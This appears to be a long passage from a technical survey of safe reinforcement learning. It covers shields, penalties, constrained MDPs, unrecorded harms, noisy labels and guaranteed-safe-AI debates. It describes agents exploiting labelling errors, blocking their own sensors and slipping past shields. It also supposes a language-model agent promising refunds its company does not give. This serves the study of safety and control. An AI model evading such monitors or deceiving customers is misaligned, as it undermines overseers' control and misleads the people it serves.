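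In both models, the additive shield changed none of the reward-maximising agent's choices, and the agent broke the limit. This happened in power management even with a 1% limit, presumably because no single choice raised the risk by much. The other two agents stayed below 20% under the same shield. Someone who tested the shield only with random actions would have concluded that it worked. In the smaller drone grid, that test would also have looked demanding, because the random agent violated the rule on 96% of runs without a shield.

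However, a random agent can be riskier than a reward-maximising one. In the larger drone grid with a 5% limit, the random agent's risk reached 10.1% under the additive shield, while the reward-maximising agent had no measurable risk. Both agents were fixed before the shield was added. An agent trained under the additive shield could learn to combine the shield's risk allowances in ways that these agents did not.

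The shields built from a log kept every agent within the limit, as the proof guarantees, and blocked far fewer choices than the zero-risk shield. For the reward-maximising agent in the smaller drone grid, the log-based shield allowed 66% of choices under the 20% limit, compared with 21% for the zero-risk shield and 24% for a memoryless one. In power management, however, the memoryless shield allowed slightly more choices than the log-based one. The online shields were only a little stricter than the log-based ones. The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the zero-risk shield, and the optimistic one was no better than the additive δ-shield.

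These results required a log of a million steps for each agent, and even then the shields interfered with some policies that already met the limit. The cautious agent in power management had a risk of 6.3%, well below the 20% limit, yet the log-based shield blocked about 2% of its choices. Heck and colleagues measure a shield's interference by the share of choices it blocks. This doesn't show how much reward the agent loses, because most of the reward could depend on a few blocked choices.

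### Letting the agent divide the risk

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues have the agent supply the information that the shield lacks. Each time the agent acts, it divides its remaining violation budget among the possible next states. The design builds on *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025), whose method needs exact transition probabilities.

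On the three-leg flight, the drone starts with a budget of 20%. If it takes the shortcut on the first leg, it crashes 10% of the time, and a crash requires a budget of 1. Let y be the budget for the second leg if it survives. The expected budget may not exceed the present one, so

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × y ≤ 0.2

and y can be at most about 11.1%. A second shortcut would require 19%, so the drone can't simply take it. It can, however, choose at random and take the shortcut about 12% of the time, which uses up the remaining budget and brings the total risk to exactly 20%. If the drone takes the detour on the first leg, it keeps the full 20% and can afford a shortcut on the second.

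The drone that survived a shortcut and the drone that took the detour are in the same concrete state, but the shield treats them differently because their budgets differ. The budgets act as a memory of past risks, which Könighofer and colleagues wanted to avoid, but this memory makes the limit hold for the whole flight.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe their shield as sound and optimal. With exact risk bounds, it allows at least as much return as any policy that meets the limit, provided that each abstract history corresponds to at most one concrete history. This seems to contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, since the two-room example satisfies that condition when the shield's input includes which room the agent is in.

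The two results are consistent because they concern different kinds of shield. In the theorem, the shield receives only the chosen action from the policy. With budgets, the agent must also assign a risk budget to each room before it knows which one it will enter. Its starting budget is 50%, so the budgets for the two rooms can add up to at most 100%. A policy that is fatal only on the left assigns 100% to the left room and 0% to the right, while a policy that is fatal only on the right does the opposite. The shield can therefore tell these policies apart in the left room by their budgets. A policy that is fatal in both rooms would need 100% for each, which the shield rejects before the agent enters either room.

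If the agent assigns a budget of q to the left room and 1 − q to the right, it can take the fatal action with exactly the probabilities that one of Heck and colleagues' saturated shields allows. Their construction fixes one division based on which choices came first in the log, while the budget shield lets the agent choose a new division on each run. With the red and blue parcels, the agent can assign 10% to red and nothing to blue, and earn the 5.00 regardless of which colour it loaded first in training.

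The optimality result therefore doesn't guarantee that the budget shield will leave every existing safe policy unchanged. If a policy outputs only actions, someone would need to work out its budgets. The natural choice for each next state is the policy's own risk of a violation from there, but calculating this requires knowing how the policy will behave in every situation that could follow. An agent that trains under the shield must also learn to divide the budget well among next states. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a heuristic to choose the budgets in their experiments, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this finds the best policy. A poor division reduces reward but not safety, because the shield checks the inequality for whatever division the agent proposes.

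The budget covers one run and resets for the next. Under a 5% limit, 10,000 training episodes could include around 500 violations without any policy exceeding the limit. If each flight has a limit of 1%, the chance of at least one crash in 100 independent flights can again reach 63%. To limit the risk over a training period, the designer would have to treat all the episodes as one long run and carry the unused budget from each to the next.

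## Penalties and cost limits in place of blocking

A shield blocks certain actions. Many designers use weaker methods, either subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks the rule or limiting how often it may break the rule on average. The labels still determine what counts as a violation, but every action remains available, and the agent will break the rule if doing so increases its total reward.

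Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that gains 12 units of reward per trip but breaks the safety rule 1% of the time. If the designer sets a penalty of 1,000 per violation, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 per trip. The shortcut therefore has a net gain of 2 units, so an agent that maximises expected return takes it every time. In general, if an action gains g and adds p to the probability of a violation, the penalty deters the agent only if it is larger than g/p, which here is 1,200.

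The gain g can depend on variables that the abstraction omits, such as whether a parcel is urgent. With a penalty of 1,500, the robot takes the long way when the shortcut saves 12 units. If the shortcut saves 20 units with an urgent parcel, the robot will use it for urgent parcels and avoid it for all others. A shield that blocked the shortcut would block it for every parcel.

Discounting weakens penalties further. If the violation comes 50 steps after the action that caused it and the discount factor γ is 0.95, the agent multiplies the penalty by 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077. A penalty of 1,000 then counts as about 77.

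### Penalties in experiments

In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues tested penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000, with and without the shields they built by sampling. The five tasks included the bouncing ball, the voltage converter and an oil pump that must keep a tank's volume within limits. The researchers repeated each training session ten times and evaluated every agent on 1,000 runs. The penalty applied only during training, so the reported costs do not include it.

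Without a shield, agents trained with small penalties had the lowest costs but violated the rule. Larger penalties made the agents safer but did not guarantee safety. Even with a penalty of 1,000, the strategy learned for the bouncing ball was unsafe.

The ball's cost structure helps to explain this. Each hit has a cost of 1, and a run ends early if the ball comes to rest. With no penalty for letting the ball stop, the lowest-cost strategy is never to hit it. A penalty of 10 doesn't change that, since keeping the ball moving for the full two minutes takes about 48 hits. With a penalty of 1,000, keeping the ball moving has a lower cost than letting it stop, but skipping a hit still reduces the expected cost if it raises the risk of the ball stopping by less than 0.1 percentage points. Training may also have included too few of these rare failures for the algorithm to learn from them. The experiments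 do not distinguish between the two explanations.

A penalty large enough to deter the agent can also stop it from learning its task. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, trained agents to cross a simulated city for a reward of 1. During school hours, pedestrians stand on the shortest route. Without a penalty, agents on the larger of two maps learned to reach the goal. With every penalty from 0.1 to 1, their average return was zero, and they still committed about 140 violations each during training. On the smaller map, the agents learned the task with every penalty, but raising it from 0.1 to 1 reduced violations only from 112 to 99. An agent that learns from penalties has to incur some before they can affect its behaviour.

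### Lowering cost among the allowed actions

Reward can also influence behaviour after a shield has ruled out unsafe actions. In Brorholt and colleagues' cruise-control task, a car must follow another as closely as possible without crashing, and cost measures how well it does this. They trained an agent without a shield, using a penalty of 10, then added a post-shield and compared several ways of choosing a replacement when it blocked an action.

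| How the replacement was chosen | Cost | Average number of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| To minimise interventions | 11,791 (+3.7%) | 11.43 (−15.3%) |
| To minimise cost | 10,768 (−5.3%) | 17.43 (+29.1%) |
| By the agent's own ranking | 11,493 (+1.1%) | 14.55 (+7.8%) |
| No replacement needed, agent trained under the shield | 6,912 (−39.2%) | Not applicable |

(The published table gives the change for the agent's own ranking as −1.1%, but the costs themselves show an increase.)

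Choosing replacements to minimise cost helped a little but made the shield intervene more often, presumably because the lowest-cost allowed action keeps the car close to the one in front, where the shield soon has to act again. Training under the shield helped far more, as the agent could optimise its whole strategy using only allowed actions. An agent trained without the shield may learn a plan that depends on forbidden actions, and replacing those actions one at a time doesn't produce a good plan.

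### Limits on expected cost

A designer who doesn't know how large to make the penalty can let the training algorithm adjust it. The usual framework is the constrained MDP, which adds a cost function C to the reward function R. Here cost measures harm, and the agent's performance counts only in the reward. The aim is to

maximise J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ)] ≤ d

If C is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, each run ends at its first violation, and costs are not discounted, then J_C(π) is the probability that a run breaks the rule.

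A Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price λ, called the multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

The algorithm improves the policy for the current λ, then adjusts λ according to how far the policy is from the limit:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_C(π) − d))

where η is a step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it is below.

Suppose the delivery robot may break the rule on at most 0.5% of trips. The best policy is to take the shortcut half the time. If λ starts at 0 and η is 10,000, each update adds 10,000 × (0.01 − 0.005) = 50 to λ, so λ takes 24 updates to reach 1,200. Until then the robot takes the shortcut on every trip. With 1,000 trips between updates, it breaks the rule about 240 times, twice as many as the limit allows.

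When λ is above 1,200, the robot never takes the shortcut, so λ falls again and the robot goes back to taking it every time. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a multiplier that responds late causes this cycle of violations and excessive caution. To correct this, the paper adds a quadratic penalty that takes effect as soon as the policy exceeds the limit.

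*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) cites a proof that, under mild conditions, constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap, meaning that the problem with the best multiplier has the same optimal value as the original constrained problem. In theory, an exact solution would therefore meet the limit whatever the reward. But the proof does not cover the policies tried before that solution is reached. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may violate its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting, and that physical systems often need further safeguards.

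Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a method from 2017, tries to keep every update within the limit. For a small change Δθ in the policy's parameters, it solves

maximise gᵀΔθ subject to J_C(π_old) + bᵀΔθ ≤ d and ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ

Here g and b are the estimated gradients of reward and cost. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, and H measures how strongly the policy responds to the change. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) states that CPO nearly satisfies the constraint at every update, up to a second-order error. *ProSh* states that such methods give no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training. Both can be true because a bounded error still allows the policy to violate the limit, and CPO works with estimated gradients.

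A policy can meet the limit exactly and still break the rule on some trips. Like the drone with its red parcels, the robot maximises its reward by using these permitted violations where they add the most reward.

Setting the cost limit d to zero removes the allowance for violations, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if violations have probability zero, but it does not prevent violations during training. Ascari and colleagues tried a zero limit on their larger map with four step sizes for the multiplier, training three agents with each.

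| Step size | Average return | Average violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.607 | 817 |
| 0.02 | 0.405 | 638 |
| 0.05 | 0.203 | 370 |
| 0.15 | 0.000 | 206 |

The returns fall in equal steps, as they would if the number of agents that learned to reach the goal fell from all three to two, then one, then none. Violations fall here largely because fewer agents learned the task.

One advantage of cost limits over shields is that they need no abstract model. The algorithm measures cost in the concrete system, under the policy it is training. For the robot that slips on wet bends, a bonus for deliveries in the rain would raise the measured cost and then the multiplier, even if nobody had modelled the weather. But the correction would come only after the robot had slipped many times.

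### Constrained learning compared with shielding

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) provides an early comparison. Its system, REVEL, combines a neural network f with a simpler controller g that a program can verify. The proof for g supplies a set φ of safe states that g never leaves, even in the worst case. In state s, REVEL uses the network's action f(s) if every possible outcome lies in φ, and otherwise uses g(s). During training, it repeatedly replaces g with a new verified controller that imitates the improved policy, so the shield becomes less restrictive where the agent needs more freedom to act.

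The REVEL paper compared its method with CPO and with DDPG, a standard algorithm, modified to penalise violations. CPO and DDPG each broke the safety rule in eight of ten tasks, but their violation counts often differed widely. In a pendulum-balancing task, CPO averaged 9,906 violations per training run and DDPG averaged 92. In a car-racing task, CPO averaged 22 and DDPG 4,956. In a version of cruise control, the final policies of both methods braked too late and hit the car in front.

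REVEL's safety guarantee depends on a worst-case model of each task, which Anderson and colleagues built by hand. For the guarantee to hold, the model must meet the same covering condition as any other sound abstraction. REVEL performed about as well as DDPG or better in seven tasks, and better than a fixed shield in four. In most tasks, computing new shields took up the large majority of the training time.

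More recent comparisons give similar results. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, tested a shield that accepts an action only if a backup controller could very probably still return the system to a known safe region. The table gives the average return and the share of safe runs at the end of training for four of the ten tasks. PPO-Lagrangian is proximal policy optimisation with a multiplier.

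| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole while moving at a set speed | 30.7, 100% safe | 152.0, 98.0% safe | 171.0, 81.1% safe |
| Reach a target past an awkwardly placed obstacle | 22.9, 100% safe | 15.3, 93.9% safe | 34.2, 0% safe |
| Drive to a target under a speed limit | 23.0, 100% safe | 22.9, 97.4% safe | 22.9, 0% safe |
| Make a simulated robot hop forward | 1,000, 100% safe | 1,005, 97.6% safe | 624, 0% safe |

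In the first two tasks, PPO-Lagrangian got the most reward and was the least safe, as one would expect if reward outweighed the penalty for violations. In the road task, it broke the speed limit on every run and gained no reward by doing so, which looks more like a training failure. The shield's perfect record with the hopping robot is less impressive because the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller chose every action.

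Goodall acknowledges that the comparison is not entirely fair. The shield starts with a backup controller and a verified safe region, while the other two methods start with no information about the system. The shield also learns its model during training, and it let some violations through before that model was accurate.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) compares methods without a shield. In two tasks that involve steering to a goal, PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 47% and 45% of episodes. CPO was safe in 86% and 82%, but its rewards were negative. The paper's own method, designed for hard constraints, got higher rewards than either but was safe in only 68% and 66% of episodes.

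In the experiments in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian seemed to struggle with small cost limits, so the researchers raised the limit to 0.5. CPO then found the best policy in two of the simpler environments while roughly keeping to the limit, but it took much longer than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge in either environment.

Ascari and colleagues' own method lies between a penalty and a shield. It estimates the probability that a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction, will be safe. It then multiplies the policy's probability of choosing that manoeuvre by this estimate and rescales the results to add up to 1. On the larger map, violations were close to zero when the estimates were learned in advance, and 83% lower than under the Lagrangian method when the estimates were learned during training.

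However, a strong enough preference can overcome this reweighting. Suppose training has led the policy to choose a manoeuvre that is only 10% safe with probability 99%, and a perfectly safe one with probability 1%. After reweighting, the policy still chooses the dangerous manoeuvre with probability

(0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 91%

Only a manoeuvre with an estimated safety of exactly zero is ruled out whatever the agent prefers.

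### Removing the shield after training

Some designers use a shield only during training and then rely on what the agent has learned. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, using six grid tasks in which the agent can't observe the full state. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes. In two of the four conditions, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. The researchers then switched it off at once in one condition and applied it with a probability that gradually fell to zero in the other. The table gives the number of episodes with a violation, averaged over the six tasks.

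| Condition | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

Suddenly removing the shield led to violations in almost half of the remaining 4,000 training episodes. An agent trained under a pre-shield has no experience of the actions the shield blocked. In the water tank, it may have learned that opening the valve at 93 litres earns a high reward, but it has never tried opening it at 94. Once the shield is gone, the agent may well treat 94 litres like 93.

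Gradual removal worked much better. When the shield is active only some of the time, the agent occasionally takes a forbidden action and receives a negative reward, so it learns to avoid such actions while the shield still prevents most accidents. Because the agent learns this caution from penalties, the method has the same weaknesses as other penalties. The few remaining violations were counted in the same six tasks and under the same rewards as in training. If the operator later raised the reward for a risky action and resumed training, the agent could unlearn its caution, and with the shield removed, nothing would block the action.

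Other experiments had less encouraging results. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports on agents that play a competitive version of *Snake*. When all agents played without a shield, those trained without one did better than those trained with one, even if the shielded agents had lost 100 points for every blocked action during training. The paper suggests that the shield's penalty for an action that could lead to a collision later is harder to learn from than a penalty for the collision itself. In Goodall's experiments too, the policies learned under the shield were unsafe when run without it.

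Once the shield is removed, its soundness proof no longer applies, and the final policy would need its own safety proof. Carr and colleagues suggest that removing the shield may make this analysis simpler, because only the network remains to be verified. But in 2020, Anderson and colleagues reported that the best available tools could not verify any of their networks within half an hour. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) allows for discarding a shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy, but recommends keeping it if that policy has no safety guarantee of its own.

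## Harms and labelling errors the symbols do not record

A shield that stays in place and uses a correct model of how the system moves can still allow harm. A robot that may not touch any marked obstacle can knock over a vase that nobody marked. Slush on a camera lens can make a red light look green. A fast vehicle can cross a footpath between safety checks. In all these cases the shield's automaton never reaches "violated", and the log of the run shows full compliance. The agent can learn to cause such unrecorded harm if doing so earns more reward.

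### Harm without a label

Suppose the robot receives a reward for each delivery, and the shortest route passes close to the vase. Slowing down would protect the vase but make deliveries slower, and neither the reward nor the rule encourages it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse agents whose objective mentions only some of the things people care about. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and people prefer higher values of each. A utility function U, which is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, represents these preferences. The agent maximises a proxy objective that is also continuous and strictly increasing, but depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L. Two further assumptions connect the attributes:

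- They share resources. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Once the resources are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another.
- Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ.

The agent moves gradually through feasible states, and its proxy objective approaches the highest attainable value. Theorem 1 shows that if the state converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could lower one of these attributes further and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy includes.

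Theorem 2 shows that this can be disastrous if, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Then for any u, however low, and any unmentioned attribute k, there is a threshold B such that if bₖ is below B, optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or less. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that this guarantee of harm fails without compactness.

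They illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

### When a rule protects some attributes

The theorem is about objectives, but it also applies to a shielded agent, which has a constraint as well. A rule such as "stay at least a metre from marked obstacles" sets a higher floor for one attribute, and the model already allows each attribute its own floor, so no new proof is needed. The theorem does require that at least one attribute people care about is absent from both the reward and the rule, and that this attribute can fall far enough.

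For example, let d be delivery speed, m the distance kept from marked obstacles and v the care taken around vases, all measured relative to their starting values. Resources limit them to d + m + v ≤ 0, and utility is

U = −(e⁻ᵈ + e⁻ᵐ + e⁻ᵛ)

so each further loss in an attribute hurts more than the last. The reward is d, the rule is m ≥ 0, and v can fall no lower than −b. The agent ends with d = b, m = 0 and v = −b.

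| Lowest possible v | Final speed d | Final distance m | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting state) | 0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −4.1 |
| −3 | 3 | 0 | −21.1 |
| −5 | 5 | 0 | −149.4 |

The rule holds in every row and protects the marked obstacles, but it does not limit the total loss, which grows the further v can fall.

A partial rule can make the outcome worse. Suppose the agent stops once d reaches 2. Without the rule, it might give up one unit each of m and v, for a utility of −5.6. With the rule, it has to give up two units of v, and utility falls to −8.5. This comparison assumes that the unconstrained agent would have divided the loss evenly, which the theorem does not imply. Still, it shows why a designer should ask what an agent will sacrifice once a rule forbids the easiest sacrifice.

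The theorem carries over only where its assumptions hold. The vase has to compete with the reward for some resource, here time. A vase in a room the robot never enters is in no danger. An agent may also break things by accident in ways the theorem doesn't cover. The floors also have to be low enough for the loss to reach the theorem's threshold, and they may not be, since a robot can break each vase only once. Finally, the agent has to keep finding ways to increase its reward. If the rule also caps everything the reward counts, as a speed limit might, an agent at the cap gains nothing by sacrificing more. Theorem 1 is probably the more useful guide for a real shielded agent. Anything unprotected that competes with the reward will tend towards its lowest value, whether or not that is a catastrophe.

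Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the agent to hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. If the proxy values the remaining attributes as people do, any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. They concede that this is difficult when the unmentioned attributes are numerous and unknown. A shield would need sensors and labels for the things its designers left out. The second remedy is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals, choosing the attributes they currently care about most. This guarantees improvement if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions. The equivalent for a shield would be to add labels between rounds of training. Someone would first have to find an unlabelled harm, such as the broken vase, or predict it by searching for such harms before deployment.

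### Labels computed from images

Even the right labels are only as reliable as the sensor that assigns them. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) built a shield for agents that learn from images. An object detector converts each image into the positions of the objects that matter for safety, and a formally verified monitor uses these positions to decide which actions are safe. The agent receives the whole image. In one game, it earns reward by collecting Xs and must avoid Os. The detector reports the positions of the agent and the Os but not the Xs, which means that much of the reward depends on variables the abstraction omits.

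One of their tasks rewards the agent for cleaning up messes and replaces any obstacle it hits with new messes, which gives it a reason to break the rule. During training on this task, an ordinary agent took 3,819 unsafe actions and the shielded agent took none. Across all four tasks, the ordinary agents took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions, while the shielded agents took none and earned similar or higher rewards. These figures are medians over at least four training sessions. The shield works in the cleaning task because the detector reports obstacles, and without a label for them it would have allowed every collision.

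The safety theorem assumes that every position the detector reports is within a distance ε of the true one, so a detector with a low average error can still violate the assumption. The theorem's conclusion, that safe(ψ(s)) holds for every state s of the run, also concerns the reported positions. For the true positions to be safe, the rule must include a margin for detection errors.

Hunt and colleagues include one in their example of an object moving in a straight line towards an obstacle. Let D be the reported distance, ε the largest possible error in that distance, v the speed, B the strongest braking and T the longest time between decisions. The monitor allows an acceleration a if

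2B(D − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

The right-hand side is 2B times the distance the object covers if it accelerates for T seconds and then brakes to a stop. At 10 m/s, with a = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, that distance is 17.35 metres. If ε is 1 metre, the monitor allows the acceleration whenever the reported distance is above 18.35 metres.

Suppose the detector reports 18.4 metres when the true distance is 16.9, an error of 1.5 metres. The monitor allows the acceleration. Half a second later the object is 11.65 metres from the obstacle and needs 12.1 metres to stop, so it crashes. If the detector misses the obstacle, it reports no distance to which the margin could apply.

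Könighofer and colleagues suggest including sensor failures in a probabilistic model. They argue that it is too optimistic to assume sensors never fail, and that assuming sensors always fail leaves no useful shield. If a detector misses 2% of obstacles, the shield can count those misses towards the permitted risk. This requires the 2% figure to be correct for the conditions in which the trained agent operates.

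### Whether optimisation can raise the error rate

An agent can cause more violations even if the detector's miss rate stays the same. Suppose the detector misses 2% of dangerous situations, and the agent proposes a dangerous action on 1% of its steps. It then breaks the rule on 0.02% of steps. If a new reward leads it to propose dangerous actions on half its steps, it breaks the rule on 1% of steps, which is fifty times as often. The agent can also keep trying if blocked attempts carry no penalty. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is about 87%.

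The agent may also be able to change what the sensor detects. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, describe a car that has to drive through a junction to collect a package and then drive back without crossing on red. The car can sense only what is ahead of it, so it can't detect the light while reversing through the junction. A common method rounds each uncertain label to its more likely value. If the light is green more often than red, this method labels a reversing car as not having passed a red light. Li and colleagues argue that the agent then has an incentive to reverse through the junction instead of waiting for green.

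If the light is red 40% of the time, the label "red" is wrong on 40% of reversing trips, though it may be almost always right on forward ones. Testing the labels only on forward trips would not reveal these errors. A label's error rate depends on the policy, as does the robot's chance of slipping on the bend.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, agents that used rounded labels failed to learn the junction task. The researchers saw exploitation more directly in a small grid world, where a robot must dig up gold and deliver it to a depot. One method estimates the chance that the robot has gold by treating every dig as independent. If a square has a 30% chance of containing gold, five digs there raise the estimate to 83%, although the true chance is still 30%. The agents usually learned to dig repeatedly in the same square.

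This is evidence that training can find and use labelling errors, but it comes from a toy problem in which the labels define success as well as safety, so a wrong label can look like progress on the task. A shield's labels only determine which actions are available, so the agent benefits from a wrong label only if it permits a rewarding action.

Li and colleagues' method trains a neural network to predict the automaton's state from the whole history, using the correct states as targets. On the junction task and one other image-based task, it did about as well as an agent given the correct state. In theory, though, the ideal network's predictions are correct only for histories that can occur under the current policy, so the network may need retraining if a new reward changes the agent's behaviour. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) also rejects the assumption of perfect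 labels, because robot sensors seldom provide them. Its method learns the automaton itself from noisy labels, and under many kinds of noise it performed about as well as methods with handcrafted automata. Neither result sets an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

When a light is hidden, a shield can allow for both red and green. The opponent in the abstract game then chooses the colour, so the shield blocks the crossing. This is sound but sometimes keeps the car from crossing on green. It also works only if the system can detect that its view is blocked, which is easier when a car reverses than when slush covers the lens.

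An agent pursuing reward can also obstruct its own sensor without aiming to deceive the shield. If a warehouse robot is rewarded for each box it stacks, it may learn to stack boxes so high that they block its camera. If the detector then finds no obstacles, the shield allows every move. Hunt and colleagues recommend applying methods from adversarial robustness, the study of how inputs can fool neural networks, to the detectors in systems like theirs.

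### Harm between decisions

Könighofer and colleagues' basic models divide time into separate steps, and the shield checks the labels once per step, so it can miss harm that happens within a step. On the ten-cell track, a cart at speed 3 moves from cell 6 to cell 9 in one step. If a person is standing in cell 8, and "collision" is true only when the cart ends a step in the person's cell, the cart can run the person over without breaking the rule. At speed 1, it would end a step in every cell on the way. An agent rewarded for speed is therefore more likely to cause harm that the labels don't record.

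One remedy is to define the label over the whole movement, so that "collision" is true if the cart passes through an occupied cell. Another is to enlarge the obstacles. If a vehicle's speed never exceeds v and the checks are T seconds apart, every point on its path lies within vT/2 of a checked position. At a top speed of 10 m/s with half a second between checks, enlarging each obstacle by 2.5 metres on every side is enough, although it may block narrow passages that the vehicle could safely use.

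Hunt and colleagues cover the gaps between decisions by proving safety for continuous motion. In their model, each decision is followed by a period of movement under the equations of motion, which may last any length of time up to T. They prove that the rule holds at every moment of that period, provided the next decision arrives within T. In the example of the object approaching an obstacle, increasing the delay from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds would increase the stopping distance from 17.35 to 22.1 metres. The designer has to include the time taken to run an object detector in T.

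### The guaranteed safe AI programme

In a simulated game, designers can list most of the relevant harms. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes formal guarantees for AI systems in much more open settings. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof or a probability bound that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model should include every future effect relevant to the specification and, if feasible, overestimate what could happen. Shields apply the same idea on a smaller scale and require the model to meet the covering condition.

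Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. World models range from none, through learned simulators and causal models audited by experts, to formally verified abstractions of the laws of physics. The top level would need no model because the specification would hold in all possible worlds. Specifications range from none to a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context. A typical shield's rule against collisions is at level 3 out of 7, the level for handwritten specifications of limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise.

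They recognise that omitted harms are a problem. A measurable proxy for harm may be reliable in ordinary situations but fail once a system optimises against it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. They conclude that a specification for a strong optimiser may have to be highly accurate. They also require that a specification can be fully satisfied, which reduces the pressure to keep optimising it. For example, an agent can meet a 1% limit on collisions and stop there. A shielded agent, however, keeps optimising its reward after it has met the specification, and this may affect whatever the specification leaves out.

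Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, in response to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy certified as safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01% and 1,000 steps, this is about 90%. The bound requires the model's error rate to stay at or below ε under the policy that the agent actually learns.

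Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. That seems right, but people might be unable to check such a model. The paper acknowledges this difficulty for models of human behaviour and suggests specifying a set of things each person might do, then verifying safety against all of them. That set may be so broad that no action can be proved safe, as with the cart whose abstract braking covered every speed.

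Critics doubt that useful models of this kind are feasible. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, gathering accurate enough data about starting conditions would be very hard. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says some of the proposals require biological knowledge far beyond current science. He favours using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't consider this a substitute for work on AI safety.

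Agustin Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the programme doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because specifications can limit the probability of harm. This answers the charge of perfectionism, though a probability limit still requires a model with trustworthy probabilities. The post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) presents the approach as suited to AI systems that people can no longer safely interact with directly, because the systems might model and exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone could construct a sound overestimate of human psychology, or write a specification that rules out its exploitation. In another exchange on the post, one participant dismissed the idea of useful sound overestimates. The other agreed that most of the proposals were undeveloped but thought some were worth saving, particularly for software security.

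Even critics see value in verified software, so the disagreement is mostly about open-ended environments, where the evidence so far favours the critics. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its research directions but describes sound abstractions of physical laws as still hard to construct. Even for Reed and Lahijanian's simulated satellite, no action was provably safe forever under the chosen abstraction.

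Narrower applications look more promising. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A synthesiser could compare each order with a list of known dangerous sequences, but judging whether an unlisted sequence is dangerous would require the biological knowledge that Hatfield-Dodds says is missing. A new pathogen would therefore be another unlabelled harm.

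### Rules for language-model agents

Language-model agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something, such as send an email or delete a file. Tool calls are already symbolic, so designers can check rules on them without an object detector. *Containment Verification* (2026) presents a formally verified layer between the agent and its tools. The layer's symbols record each action's type and arguments, events at the boundary between agent and tools, and the state of the system, and every rule has to be a condition on these.

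A rule could forbid emails to addresses outside a company. Forbidding misleading emails would be much harder, because whether a message misleads depends on its meaning and on facts the system state may not contain. If training rewards an agent for satisfying customers, the agent might learn to promise refunds that the company doesn't give, in messages that break no rule. *Containment Verification* leaves properties that its symbols do not record to methods that work on the text the model generates.

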